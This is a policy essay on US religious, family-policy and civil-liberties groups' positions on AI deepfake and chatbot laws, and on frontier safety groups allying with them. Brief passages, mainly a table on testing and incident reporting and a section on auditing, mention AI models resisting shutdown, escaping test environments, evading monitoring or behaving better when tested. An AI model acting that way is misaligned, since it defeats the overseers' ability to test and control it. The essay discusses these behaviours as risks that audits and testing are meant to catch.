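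Southern Baptists offer a third account, which grounds the wrong in sexual morality. In *On Banning Pornography*, a resolution of June 2025, the Southern Baptist Convention stated that God intended sexuality for marriage between one man and one woman, and that lust is itself a sin. Christianity Today reported that the resolution urged Congress and the states to ban "the creation, publication, hosting, and distribution of pornographic content" in all media. The vote came a few weeks after Trump signed the Take It Down Act.

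All three accounts condemn the deepfakes that the Act covers. They differ on images of people who consented or who do not exist. The table applies each account to cases that AI makes common. Its entries are inferred from the reasoning of each account, and no single group has endorsed all of them.

| Case | Lack of consent | Exploitation | Sexual morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a real woman, published against her will | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
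| AI-edited pornography of an adult who agreed to it | No objection | Wrong if someone took advantage of her need | Wrong |
| AI pornography that shows no real person | No objection | Wrong if it preys on its users | Wrong |
| Chatbot that conducts a sexual role-play with a child | Wrong, since a child cannot consent | Wrong, and the company is responsible | Wrong |
| Laws that follow | Take It Down Act, DEFIANCE Act | Those, plus duties and liability for companies whose products profit from vulnerable people | A ban on all pornography |

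Family-policy groups worry that AI products will gradually take the place of family ties. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, argues in *Fighting for a Better Future* that companies design much of today's AI "to hack the human person for easy profit", and that young people lose the chance of "real relationships and true competence". He does not want to stop the technology. He compares good regulation to river engineering, which cannot stop a river but can prevent a flood by closing off some channels.

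The addendum to the record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's September hearing, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), includes a survey on AI from the Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and family life. It also includes a statement by Dawn Hawkins, who chairs the board of the Digital Childhood Alliance. Hawkins argued that online abuse does real-world harm and that the law must treat it that way. After the Take It Down Act was signed, Tutor argued for Heritage that targeted rules on chatbots can follow the same route through Congress.

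NCOSE's most urgent request has been for Congress and the president to leave state laws alone. Industry complains that 50 sets of rules are unworkable, but NCOSE answers that companies already locate their users to sell advertising, so they could adjust safety settings by state. In the same appeal, NCOSE says Congress had not passed a single child online safety bill in 25 years. That omits the Take It Down Act, which sets higher penalties when the victim is a minor and whose signing NCOSE's staff had attended months earlier. NCOSE may be counting only laws on how companies design services for children, but it does not make that clear in the appeal.

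### Made in God's image

Religious groups start from a belief about what a human being is. In 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI, which it describes as the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. In June 2023 the denomination's delegates adopted *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which declares that people have worth because they bear God's image, and that this worth is "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society".

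The delegates expected AI to surpass human ability in some ways, but they did not think this lowered anyone's standing, because they did not believe human worth depended on ability. They asked government and industry leaders, in general terms, to develop, regulate and use AI with "the utmost care and discernment".

The resolution also bears on the most extreme risks. Its last clause affirms that God will end the world in his own time and that no technology can usurp his power. A believer might take this as a reason not to fear human extinction through AI. But the delegates also said that Christians must shape these technologies before the damage is done, which could imply a duty to prevent a catastrophe.

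AI law has not stayed on the Southern Baptist Convention's agenda. The convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) has nothing on it. The closest item, on the church in a digital age, rules out virtual baptism. The proposed list also included resolutions on assisted suicide, immigration and who may serve as a pastor. Delegates adopted 11 resolutions in June 2026, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026).

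On 21 May 2025, two days after the Take It Down Act was signed, two evangelical ministers wrote a more pointed letter to President Trump. Johnnie Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. Others later signed the letter, including the head of the Assemblies of God. *Christianity in the Age of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) includes the text. The ministers welcomed AI that cures diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Few moral advocates have addressed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so directly.

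The signatories made a modest request. They suggested that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, and include ethicists and people of faith. They proposed no limit on development. They wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down and that America had to win the AI race, though not "at any cost". Those wishes conflict if the quickest way to win is to build the kind of machine they reject, and they do not explain what the country should do in that case.

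The Future of Life Institute, a frontier safety group that campaigns to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, shared the letter with journalists, according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. This shows that the institute promoted the letter but does not establish that the institute wrote it.

Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that urges caution over the technology, gave the usual summary of the evangelical objection. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that people have a special place on Earth because God created them in his image, and "are not to be superseded by anything else". This makes most sense as an objection to machines ranking above people. A machine could beat every mathematician alive without contradicting the Southern Baptist resolution, but giving it authority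 over human affairs would be much harder to reconcile with the belief that people alone are moral agents. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast and calls himself a heterodox Christian, told Woolf that even trying to create something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things anyone could do.

The Vatican made a similar argument about idolatry. *Antiqua et Nova*, its January 2025 note on AI, warns against "substituting God for an artifact of human making", a passage Perrigo quotes. It also calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity". That is a judgement about what AI is, and it could hold even if AI outperformed people at every task. But idolatry is something worshippers do, so legislators can do little about it.

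Catholic teaching on work and power gives moral advocates further grounds for action. Pope Francis asked whether AI would meet humanity's needs or enrich "the few technological giants". Within weeks of his election in May 2025, Leo XIV spoke of defending "human dignity, justice and labor" in a new industrial revolution. A year later he made AI the subject of *Magnifica humanitas*, his first encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compared this to Francis's treatment of climate change as a religious duty. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attended the presentation at the Vatican.

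Religious groups have been most specific when asking Congress not to act. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to congressional leaders opposing the federal moratorium on AI. The National Association of Evangelicals joined them. Its *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* gives as the reason that federal and state governments both have important roles in protecting citizens from abuse.

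### The Alliance for a Better Future

On 23 March 2026 the conservative groups in this movement gained a joint organisation, the Alliance for a Better Future. Littlejohn traces it to a group chat that conservative policy specialists set up in the summer of 2025 to fight the moratorium. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, they stayed in touch and met in September to plan for the next attempt at one. Their slogan was "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state AI laws only if it passes strong protections of its own. Meanwhile they would promote state laws, including age limits on companion chatbots.

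Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) introduced Janet Kelly, a former Virginia health secretary, as chief executive and Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur, as chairman. The group planned to spend at least $10 million that year. Littlejohn chairs its policy council, which has representatives from nine organisations, including NCOSE, the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project.

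The launch release also named the Heritage Foundation, and Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* repeated this. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, also reported it, then published a correction saying Heritage was not part of the Alliance.

The release led with OnMessage's 5–9 March poll of likely voters. In it, 83% were concerned about the development of AI, and 81% wanted AI companies to have safeguards to protect consumers and children, while 10% did not. Majorities this large probably reflect the direction of opinion, but an advocacy group paid for the poll. The only alternative to safeguards was for companies to "operate without restrictions", which few people support. Another question set a candidate who wanted to protect the public, "especially minors", against one who said the country could not restrict AI because of China. Respondents preferred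 the first by 77% to 13%. Neither question required respondents to give up anything, such as privacy or a useful product, in exchange for safeguards.

Other results came from agree-or-disagree questions, which tend to inflate agreement. The release gives no sample size, and it claims especially strong support among Republican primary voters without giving a figure for them. The launch video describes 83% of likely voters as "83 percent of Americans". The poll also did not measure how much the issue matters to voters, who can favour safeguards and still vote on the price of groceries.

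The launch video includes the question, "Are we going to control AI, or is AI going to control us?" A frontier safety group could use the same line, but the video goes on to illustrate the danger with grieving families, suicide notes and online predators.

### The argument and the replies to it

Most of these groups argue that chatbots seriously harm some children, that companies' design choices cause much of that harm, and that parents cannot prevent it alone. They conclude that the law should make companies test their products before children use them and answer for any harm the products cause.

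Critics regard the claim of serious harm as a moral panic. The Alliance for the Future, a strongly pro-AI group that is separate despite the similar name, formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. The critics have a real argument, because chatbots are so widely used that they will turn up in the lives of many teenagers who come to harm for other reasons. Torney reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. Raine cited an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week might talk about suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves, but the estimate doesn't measure how many of those deaths ChatGPT caused.

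The advocates' best reply is the transcripts, which record what the product wrote to Adam Raine, a boy in crisis. There was no such record in earlier scares about films or video games. The transcripts can show that the safeguards failed, though they cannot prove that he would otherwise have lived. Evidence of that failure is enough to make the case for someone who thinks a company must show that its product is safe before selling it to children.

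Torney argues that chatbots validate users constantly and ask follow-up questions to keep them talking, and that this works especially well on adolescents, who crave approval. The same qualities may also comfort people. Torney calls the companies' claim that companions reduce loneliness "false and dangerous", but his footnote for it cites a Harvard Business School working paper titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. He replies with his own tests, which showed bad responses in a crisis but did not measure loneliness. A companion might comfort most of its users and fail the few in most danger, and a legislator would then have to weigh one group against the other.

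The parents who testified answer the common view that parents are responsible for their children's use of technology by saying they could not supervise something they did not know about. The Raines thought ChatGPT was for homework. Torney cites a survey in which seven in ten teenagers used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew, and he reported that parents could not turn off Meta AI on Instagram. Mandi Furniss, the mother who had testified as Jane Doe, said in the Alliance's release, "No parent should have to fight a machine for the mind of their child." The parents' lack of knowledge and control is a strong reply to the charge of negligence, but a weaker argument for keeping every under-18 away from companions, because better information and an off switch would deal with much of the problem.

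In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future disputes the final step of this argument. It argues that lawmakers have always dealt with misused inventions by banning the harmful act and leaving the technology alone, and that fraud should be illegal whatever tools the criminal uses. This principle works well for deepfakes, and the criminal provisions of the Take It Down Act follow it. But it fits chatbots badly, because when a chatbot encourages a child to self-harm, there may be no human offender to charge, leaving the company as the only party that could be held responsible.

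The comparison with toys and medicines has limits. Regulators test a drug for a stated use and accept some harm for its benefits, but people use a general chatbot for almost anything. Raine's demand for a guarantee of safety is stricter than drug law, and no current method of training chatbots could meet it. Torney's request for compulsory testing and publication of failures is more realistic.

### Where the advocates disagree

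The groups agree that AI harms children, but not on what counts as harm. *Family Policy Alliance Announces Partnership to Protect Kids* (DeRoche, 2026), on the group's partnership with the Alliance for a Better Future, lists "gender confusion" alongside self-harm and suicide among the subjects to which AI exposes adolescents. Common Sense Media's four requests include nothing similar, and many of the liberal groups that backed the Take It Down Act would see a law that treated gender confusion as a harm as an attack on transgender teenagers. A bill can avoid the dispute by naming particular harms, such as encouragement of suicide. A general duty to protect children from harmful content would leave a regulator to decide what counts as harmful.

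They also differ over who should decide. Littlejohn wants to "put parents in the driver's seat". Torney wants companies to limit under-18s' access to companions, and his list does not include an exception for parents who approve. They disagree less about liability. In the Alliance's poll, 88% agreed that the government should hold companies liable when dangerous information from AI leads to harm.

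Superintelligence divides these groups most, though they seldom argue about it. Even a weak chatbot can harm a child, and a far more capable system could pass every test Torney proposes. Concern about child safety or sexual exploitation therefore gives advocates no reason to oppose building superintelligence. Religious advocates do have a reason, but they draw different conclusions. Allen considers the attempt blasphemous, while Moore and Rodriguez want the United States to win the AI race without building machines that nobody can control.

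## The objections of civil-liberties and privacy groups

The people who opposed the Take It Down Act were not defending the conduct it punishes, as Brown shows in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, which the libertarian magazine Reason ran just after the House vote. She quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Future of Free Speech, a think tank devoted to free expression. All four worry about how the law will be used beyond the case that prompted it. Legislators had Elliston Berry in mind when they voted, but anyone can file a removal request, and every later administration inherits the power to enforce the Act.

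Ashkhen Kazaryan of the Future of Free Speech accepted that the Act answers "real harms" but feared what it would become under a government "increasingly willing to regulate speech". The critics' best evidence came from President Trump, who told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too, if you don't mind."

Some of the opposition came from victims' advocates. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for laws against non-consensual intimate imagery, refused to support the bill. Like most critics, it objected mainly to the removal duty.

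### Lawful pictures and the 48-hour clock

A platform that receives a removal request risks a civil penalty if it leaves up an unlawful picture, but the Act protects it from claims if it deletes a lawful one. Its own terms of service usually allow such deletions anyway. Jason Kelley of the EFF expects companies to handle requests with automated filters, which often flag commentary and news reporting by mistake.

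The 12 organisations that wrote to the Senate in February 2025, including the CDT, also pointed out that the criminal part of the Act makes exceptions for commercial pornography made with consent and for matters of public concern, but the removal part does not. A news photograph of a topless protest could therefore be safe from prosecution but still have to be removed if one of the protesters complained.

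Lawyers do not yet agree on how much checking the Act requires. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out two readings of a "valid" request. Under the first, a request is valid once it contains the required information, so removal is almost automatic. Under the second, the picture must actually be non-consensual, so a moderator has two days to settle a dispute about consent between strangers. The clause protecting platforms from liability seems to require some judgement, because it refers to facts that make the unlawful publication "apparent". Platforms are therefore less certain of protection in hard cases.

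The FTC's guidance partly answers this objection. According to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, the agency wants platforms to tell people whether they removed a reported picture "or if not, why". So the FTC accepts that platforms will sometimes refuse. But the explanation goes to the person who complained, and no one has to explain a removal to the person whose post was taken down.

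Supporters have a stronger reply in how platforms behaved without a deadline. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes research co-authored at the University of Michigan on how X handled reports of AI-made nudes. X removed the pictures far more quickly when the complaint cited copyright law than when it cited the platform's own rules, so it could evidently act fast when a law backed the request. Copyright is little help to most victims, though, because the person who took a photograph normally owns the rights to it.

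Not all critics expect the removal duty to fail. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, a guest post from the day the duty took effect, lists the usual objections and then says the duty could do a lot of good. Its author had studied "nudify" apps and found that victims dread a future employer or partner searching for their name and finding the pictures. Many platforms could adapt the procedures they already had for removing copyright violations and child sexual abuse material. But the post says victims probably could not keep up with software that produces endless new versions of a picture, since they must report each one.

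No documented case of wrongful removal under the Act appears to have come to light since May 2026. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a person whose picture is removed may never learn why, and the Act gives them no appeal that would leave a record. The Techdirt post asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how often they restore a picture, and suggested the end of 2026 as a fair deadline. No platform appears to have published these figures yet, so supporters cannot show that the removal duty is working either.

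### False complaints

The Act's main safeguard against dishonest complaints is the statement of good faith that each request must contain, according to the National Law Review. The Act sets no penalty for lying and gives the person who posted the picture no right to contest its removal. Even copyright law's removal system, which Brown calls notoriously easy to abuse, lets someone whose video is taken down send a counter-notice to have it restored and sue a claimant who knowingly made a false claim.

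According to the Techdirt post, the people most at risk are sex workers, and gay and transgender people who post about their lives. An adult performer's enemies could report her lawful work as non-consensual. The Act may also help her less than it helps other victims. According to a critique on Eric Goldman's blog, its wording could exclude anyone who has ever shared intimate content publicly or commercially, even if they never agreed to release the picture at issue. A court could avoid that result by applying the exception only to the pictures she chose to sell.

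Congress had a reason not to copy the counter-notice procedure from copyright law. A counter-notice would let an abusive former partner demand that the picture be restored and draw the victim into another fight with him. A penalty for knowingly false complaints would not have this drawback and would barely burden honest complainants.

### Encrypted services

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. The company that carries the message therefore cannot search it for copies of a forbidden picture. In April 2025 a group that included the ACLU, the Internet Society and New America's Open Technology Institute objected to the lack of an exemption for private messaging and storage. They feared that companies would weaken or drop encryption to comply.

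The threat to encryption remains a matter of interpretation. The law's text can be read narrowly, because the removal duty falls on services that mainly provide a forum for what users post, and a private conversation is hardly a forum. Platforms also have to look only for known identical copies, and a company that cannot see its users' files may not know of any. Since May, however, the FTC, which would bring any enforcement case, has moved away from that reading. ZwillGen notes that the agency's compliance guidance describes messaging services as covered platforms. No enforcement action against an encrypted service is publicly known.

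The same dispute has returned over another bill, the STOP CSAM Act, which targets child sexual abuse material. Congress may soon pass it as part of the annual defence legislation, according to Mullin's (2026) article for the EFF, *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing at which Matthew Raine testified, announced in July that he had got the act into the Senate's version. Mullin argues that it threatens everyone who uses encrypted messaging. If the act stays in the defence bill, legislators who agree with her will have to vote against the military's budget to oppose it.

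### Selective enforcement

*America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* (Feiner, 2026) reports two fears that Mary Anne Franks, the president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, has about the FTC. One is that the agency will never enforce the Act against the biggest companies, and that they endorsed it because they knew this. The other is that the agency will use the Act against organisations the administration dislikes, such as Wikipedia, or against educational material for gay and transgender teenagers. Even if the FTC lost such a case, other platforms would learn from it what to delete.

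The FTC's conduct outside its enforcement of the Take It Down Act gives some support to the fear of political targeting. According to Techdirt, the agency sued a transgender-health non-profit in June 2026, a month after a federal court found that the FTC's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. In enforcing the Act itself, the agency has so far kept to the obvious targets. Wikipedia was not among the companies that received the chairman's letter in May, and the later warning letters went to nudify sites.

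The suspicion that large companies have little to fear has more support. X is the natural test. Its chief executive attended the signing ceremony, and Feiner cites a New York Times estimate that its chatbot Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The FTC did not sue over those images, which proves nothing because the removal duty had not yet begun, but it has not sued any large platform since.

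NCOSE answers that the Act is being enforced and points to the seizure of websites. The Justice Department seized those sites under the criminal provisions, which do not depend on the FTC. The seizures show that prosecutors are willing to use the Act, but few of its critics had doubted that.

### The precedent of FOSTA-SESTA

Civil-liberties groups had been through a similar fight in 2018, when Congress merged FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against online sex trafficking. The sponsors' main target was Backpage, a classified-advertising site that a Senate inquiry had accused of helping traffickers sell children. The resulting law made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also narrowed Section 230's protection for websites so that states could prosecute them, and victims could sue them, over sex trafficking.

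The coalition, much like the later one, included anti-trafficking organisations such as ECPAT, the conservative Faith & Freedom Coalition, and companies such as Oracle and 21st Century Fox. The Internet Association, then the trade body of the largest internet companies, opposed the bill until its sponsors narrowed the wording in November 2017, and then endorsed it. The EFF, the ACLU, the CDT and groups of sex workers opposed the bill. The Justice Department warned that part of the package would make traffickers harder to prosecute. The House passed the package by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

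Websites reacted before anyone had sued them. Craigslist closed its personal ads across the United States, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Sex workers reported losing the sites where they had found clients and shared safety information. Some said they had returned to the street or had to accept worse terms from the remaining sites.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had brought one case under the law's new criminal provision in three years and that no victim had won damages. Prosecutors were succeeding with older charges such as money laundering and racketeering. Federal agents had seized Backpage days before the president signed the law.

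The history of FOSTA-SESTA supports the critics' claim that a law can do harm by making companies cautious, even if the government rarely enforces it. The near-unanimous votes for the law and the approval of large companies did not predict its effects. The harm fell on sex workers, who are again among those likely to lose the most.

The two laws work differently, however. FOSTA-SESTA made websites liable for a whole category of user activity, so the safest response was to close any section where that activity might occur. The Take It Down Act requires a platform to act on a specific picture after a complaint about it, and the platform keeps its Section 230 protection against private lawsuits. A cautious company will delete too many pictures, but it has little reason to shut a service. Prosecutors have also used the new Act several times already, whereas FOSTA's criminal provision was found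 to have been rarely used.

FOSTA-SESTA may be a closer precedent for laws on chatbots, many of which would make companies liable for what their products do in general. A company that cannot guarantee that every conversation with a teenager will be safe may turn teenagers away. Anthropic already bars under-18s from its chatbot, Claude.

### Why age checks burden adults

To apply a rule only to children, a company has to know which of its users are children. It can find out only by checking everyone's age, so adults have to prove theirs too. This is the basis of the privacy argument against age assurance, and it holds however good the reason for protecting children is.

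The usual methods of checking age all have drawbacks. Checking a government document is accurate but reveals the user's identity to the company or its contractor. Estimating age from a face scan may avoid that, but it cannot reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, and it requires the company to handle biometric data. Either way, people lose the assurance that nobody can connect them with what they read or ask. This matters more with chatbots than with most websites, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, violent partners and sexual doubts. Some people will not ask these questions if they must show a passport first.

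The GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots and minors, would originally have required every user to open an account and prove their age, and typing in a date of birth would not have been enough, according to Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. The EFF added that companies would have had to repeat the checks, and that millions of people have out-of-date details on their identity documents. The bill's sponsors later narrowed it to AI companions. The EFF acknowledged that this addressed some of its broadest objections, but the amended bill still ties the age check to a person's real identity.

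Sponsors of other bills often deny that their bills require age checks. The KIDS Act, a House package on children's online safety, contains a clause disclaiming any such requirement. In an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, Mullin argued that the rest of the package makes the clause ineffective, because it sets different age rules for different services and a company subject to all of them would find it safest to check everyone's age.

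Newer ways of checking age reveal less about the user. A government office or bank that already knows a woman's date of birth can put a digital credential on her phone. When a website asks, the phone sends only a cryptographic proof that she is over 18. In the better designs, the issuer does not learn which site she visited. The European Commission published a design for an app of this kind in 2025. Alternatively, a phone can estimate her age from her face, delete the scan and send the website only the result.

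These methods meet the objection that age assurance must create a store of identity documents. They do less for people who have no suitable document or phone, and running a face scan on the phone does not make it more accurate. They also help only if companies use them. A law that requires "reasonable" checks leaves the choice to the company, which may prefer to keep fuller records in case someone sues it. Legislators could deal with that by requiring the method that reveals least and forbidding companies to keep the data. The critics would still object in principle to people having to prove their age before reading, but their practical objections would be much weaker.

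### The EFF against the CHATBOT Act

The argument over chatbots is about what parents may see as well as users' ages. The CHATBOT Act, a bill by two Republican and two Democratic senators, would require minors to get a parent's consent to open a chatbot account and companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents can monitor use. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), published in July, presents the EFF's case against the bill.

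Mullin's first complaint about the CHATBOT Act is that it treats a 17-year-old much like an eight-year-old. COPPA, a 1998 federal law, requires websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The CHATBOT Act would extend a similar requirement to older teenagers, who don't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or use a search engine. Mullin thinks the bill would have companies gather more information about children, which COPPA was meant to limit.

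The EFF also objects to the record that parents would receive, quoting the bill as giving them a "full record of the conversations and activity" and tools to analyse it. Hackers would want that archive, and so might the lawyers in a divorce. The bill does not require age verification, but its duties apply when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor. The EFF expects companies to ask for identity documents or face scans to protect themselves. Companies would also have to confirm that the adult giving consent is the parent, which a cryptographic proof of age would not establish.

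The sponsors' summary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) describes a milder measure. Family accounts would be optional for teenagers, though accounts without one would stay at the most protective settings. Companies could not use minors' data for targeted advertising, which would be a gain for privacy. But every minor would still need a parent's verified consent, so making family accounts optional does not remove the part Mullin objects to most.

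The objection to the archive is more doubtful. Chatbot companies already store conversations by default, which is how Adam Raine's parents came to read his. The bill would make that record harder to delete and let parents read it, and the value of that depends on the family. Access might have alerted the Raines in time, but it might also expose a gay teenager to a hostile father or stop a girl from asking a chatbot about abuse at home. A bill that required companies to warn parents of a suicidal crisis, without handing over every conversation, would meet much of the Raines' complaint with less intrusion. The EFF would rather that the FTC enforce the laws it already has against unsafe or misleading products, and that Congress wait for the agency's inquiry into how chatbot companies protect children, though parents who want answers now will find that slow.

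### Where privacy groups part company

Privacy groups disagree about the main threat to privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center focuses on what companies do with people's data and has tended to support rules on how services treat children. It backed the Take It Down Act, and in court it defended California's 2022 law requiring online services to design their products with children in mind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is more concerned with anonymity and the power that laws give officials. In August 2026, the day before a Senate committee vote, EFF's *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote* (2026) opposed four bills: the Kids Online Safety Act, the CHATBOT Act, the SCREEN Act (which would have pornography sites check ages), and the Youth AI Privacy Act.

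The Youth AI Privacy Act would give children special protection for the data that AI companies hold on them. Daly (2026), in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, objects for the EFF that companies would have to collect more data to tell which users qualify. The EFF has long wanted a privacy law that covers everyone, so that companies wouldn't need to identify children. The argument is sound, but Congress has failed for decades to pass such a law. A group that supports the children's version can reasonably reply that it is better to protect children now than to wait for a broader law that may never pass.

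The opponents of these bills are a mixed coalition too. Feiner lists both the libertarian Cato Institute and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that favours regulating technology companies. TechFreedom, which distrusts regulation, and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which defends sexual freedom, both signed the February 2025 letter against the Take It Down Act. Some of the opponents' arguments are close to those of the family-policy groups on the other side. The Reason Foundation and the EFF both say that the GUARD Act overrides parents who would allow their teenager a companion chatbot, and the Alliance for a Better Future also wants to put parents in charge.

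The two sides largely agreed on preemption. The EFF, the ACLU, the CDT and the Electronic Privacy Information Center all opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws, as did Common Sense Media and NCOSE, though they wanted to protect different laws. NCOSE was concerned with children's safety, while the civil-liberties groups were concerned largely with state rules on personal data and on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. By opposing preemption, the EFF also defended the states' power to pass age-check laws, which it fights in state legislatures and courts.

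## The case for frontier safety groups joining these coalitions

Some people whose main fear is losing control of AI want a closer alliance than the one against preemption. They think frontier safety groups should campaign with moral advocacy groups on children, families and other present-day concerns, because that is the most likely way to get rules on the most capable models.

Their reasons are scattered across interviews, talks and essays. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

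1. The public ranks extinction low among its worries about AI, so fear of extinction cannot move lawmakers by itself.
2. Harm to children is what made AI safety a subject of political debate.
3. The same legal tools, such as testing before release, audits, transparency and liability, would protect children and reduce severe risks.
4. Organised groups have votes and local standing that experts lack.
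5. Harm to children and loss of control have a common cause, which is that AI companies do not answer to the public.

No advocate defends all five claims. Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, supports the claims about children and legal tools, but he does not ask frontier safety groups to join anything. John Sherman, who runs a media organisation called the AI Risk Network, and Alex McCoy, who led the left-wing side of the campaign group Humans First, do want a broad alliance.

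### Starting with children

Sherman was a television producer in Baltimore until he read a 2023 article predicting that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he says extinction is still his main concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll, and he thinks safety advocates who won't take up the public's other concerns are stuck.

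Waging Nonviolence (2025), a publication on protest movements, attributes the low ranking to the lack of a grievance. People join a movement when they feel a serious injustice that others share, but most people enjoy their chatbots, and a future in which machines surpass humans is hard to picture. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to the field, compares two campaigns from early 2026. About 300 people marched through London in the largest protest that PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction, had ever held, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But the signatories, unlike the marchers, had a particular project to defeat.

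The founder wants people to keep talking about extinction. The whole strategy depends on what the founder calls a wager that parents who first worry about a companion chatbot will learn why nobody can make such systems reliably safe, and will then see what that means for more powerful ones. But those parents could equally decide that the solution is to take away their child's phone.

Weiss's claim is more about lawmakers than parents. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* (2025), he says that "the kids angle" made safety part of a conversation that had been about "how do we win the race against China". Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, suggests in *AI & Child Safety* that this is because a company can often blame an adult for misusing a product, but few people will accept that excuse when the user is a child.

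Concern about frontier AI can also draw attention to child safety. Bruce Reed, who led work on President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Hendrix in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, is now head of AI at Common Sense Media. In *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, Reed (2026) begins with the Trump administration's renewed interest in reviewing the most advanced models before release, which followed Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos. He then asks why children's chatbots get less scrutiny than their pajamas. A child-safety advocate was using the attention that a frontier model had brought to testing. Each movement may therefore have something to offer the other, though this weakens the claim that frontier safety groups can get a hearing only through child safety.

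### The same tools for different harms

Weiss compares chatbots to car seats. Manufacturers have to test new seats, and a seat that lets the child fly through the windscreen can't be used. He preferred the original version of a California bill, which would have required developers to submit their models to a safety audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a narrower version in 2025. Weiss thinks the benefits of testing products for harm will reach well beyond children.

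Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and technology at the London School of Economics, offers a more general reason. She prefers laws that regulate how companies design and check their products over laws that list harms and punish them, because the first kind can catch dangers that nobody has yet thought of. She adds that adults are as vulnerable as children to a flattering chatbot.

The table shows how the main tools could serve both purposes. The examples are illustrations and do not come from any one bill.

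| Tool | Use in protecting children | Use against severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Does the chatbot encourage self-harm? | Does the model help to make biological weapons or resist shutdown? |
| Independent audit | Do the safeguards for teenagers work as advertised? | Does the company follow its own safety and security plans? |
| Incident reporting | Conversations in which safeguards failed during a crisis | Models that escaped a test environment or evaded monitoring |
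| Liability | Compensation for bereaved families | Compensation after a disaster, if the company can pay |

Child-safety and frontier-safety laws would overlap mostly in their legal procedures. A testing law has to settle who runs the tests, what access the testers get, what the company must publish and what happens when a product fails. Once legislators have settled this for children's chatbots, they could add tests for weapons or loss of control by amendment, which is easier than creating a new system. The tests themselves would have little in common, since a model could respond perfectly to a suicidal teenager and still help someone make a pathogen. Liability rules would carry over least well, because a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets or leave nobody to sue.

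Some of the moral advocates' favourite measures hardly overlap with the aims of frontier safety groups. Weiss calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most regulation concerning children, but checking a user's age does not show what a model can do.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, accepts the overlap but would start with a broader law. He told Transformer that, ideally, federal law would require transparency about frontier companies' safety and security practices and audits of whether those practices work, with risks to children as one part of that framework. He is glad that policymakers take child safety seriously but fears "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Separate laws could place conflicting demands on companies and still leave gaps. Brundage now works on independent auditing, and the podcast episode *Why AI Needs Independent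 Auditors, with Miles Brundage* covers his scale of assurance levels, which runs from basic transparency to checks strict enough to support an international treaty. It also covers what he calls the Volkswagen problem, after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Auditors of children's chatbots and of frontier models would both have to guard against products that behave better when tested.

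Brundage's position supports joining only if a frontier safety group uses the hearings on a narrow companion-chatbot bill to argue for general audits, which would advance his framework. If it only helped to pass the bill, it would add to the patchwork of AI laws.

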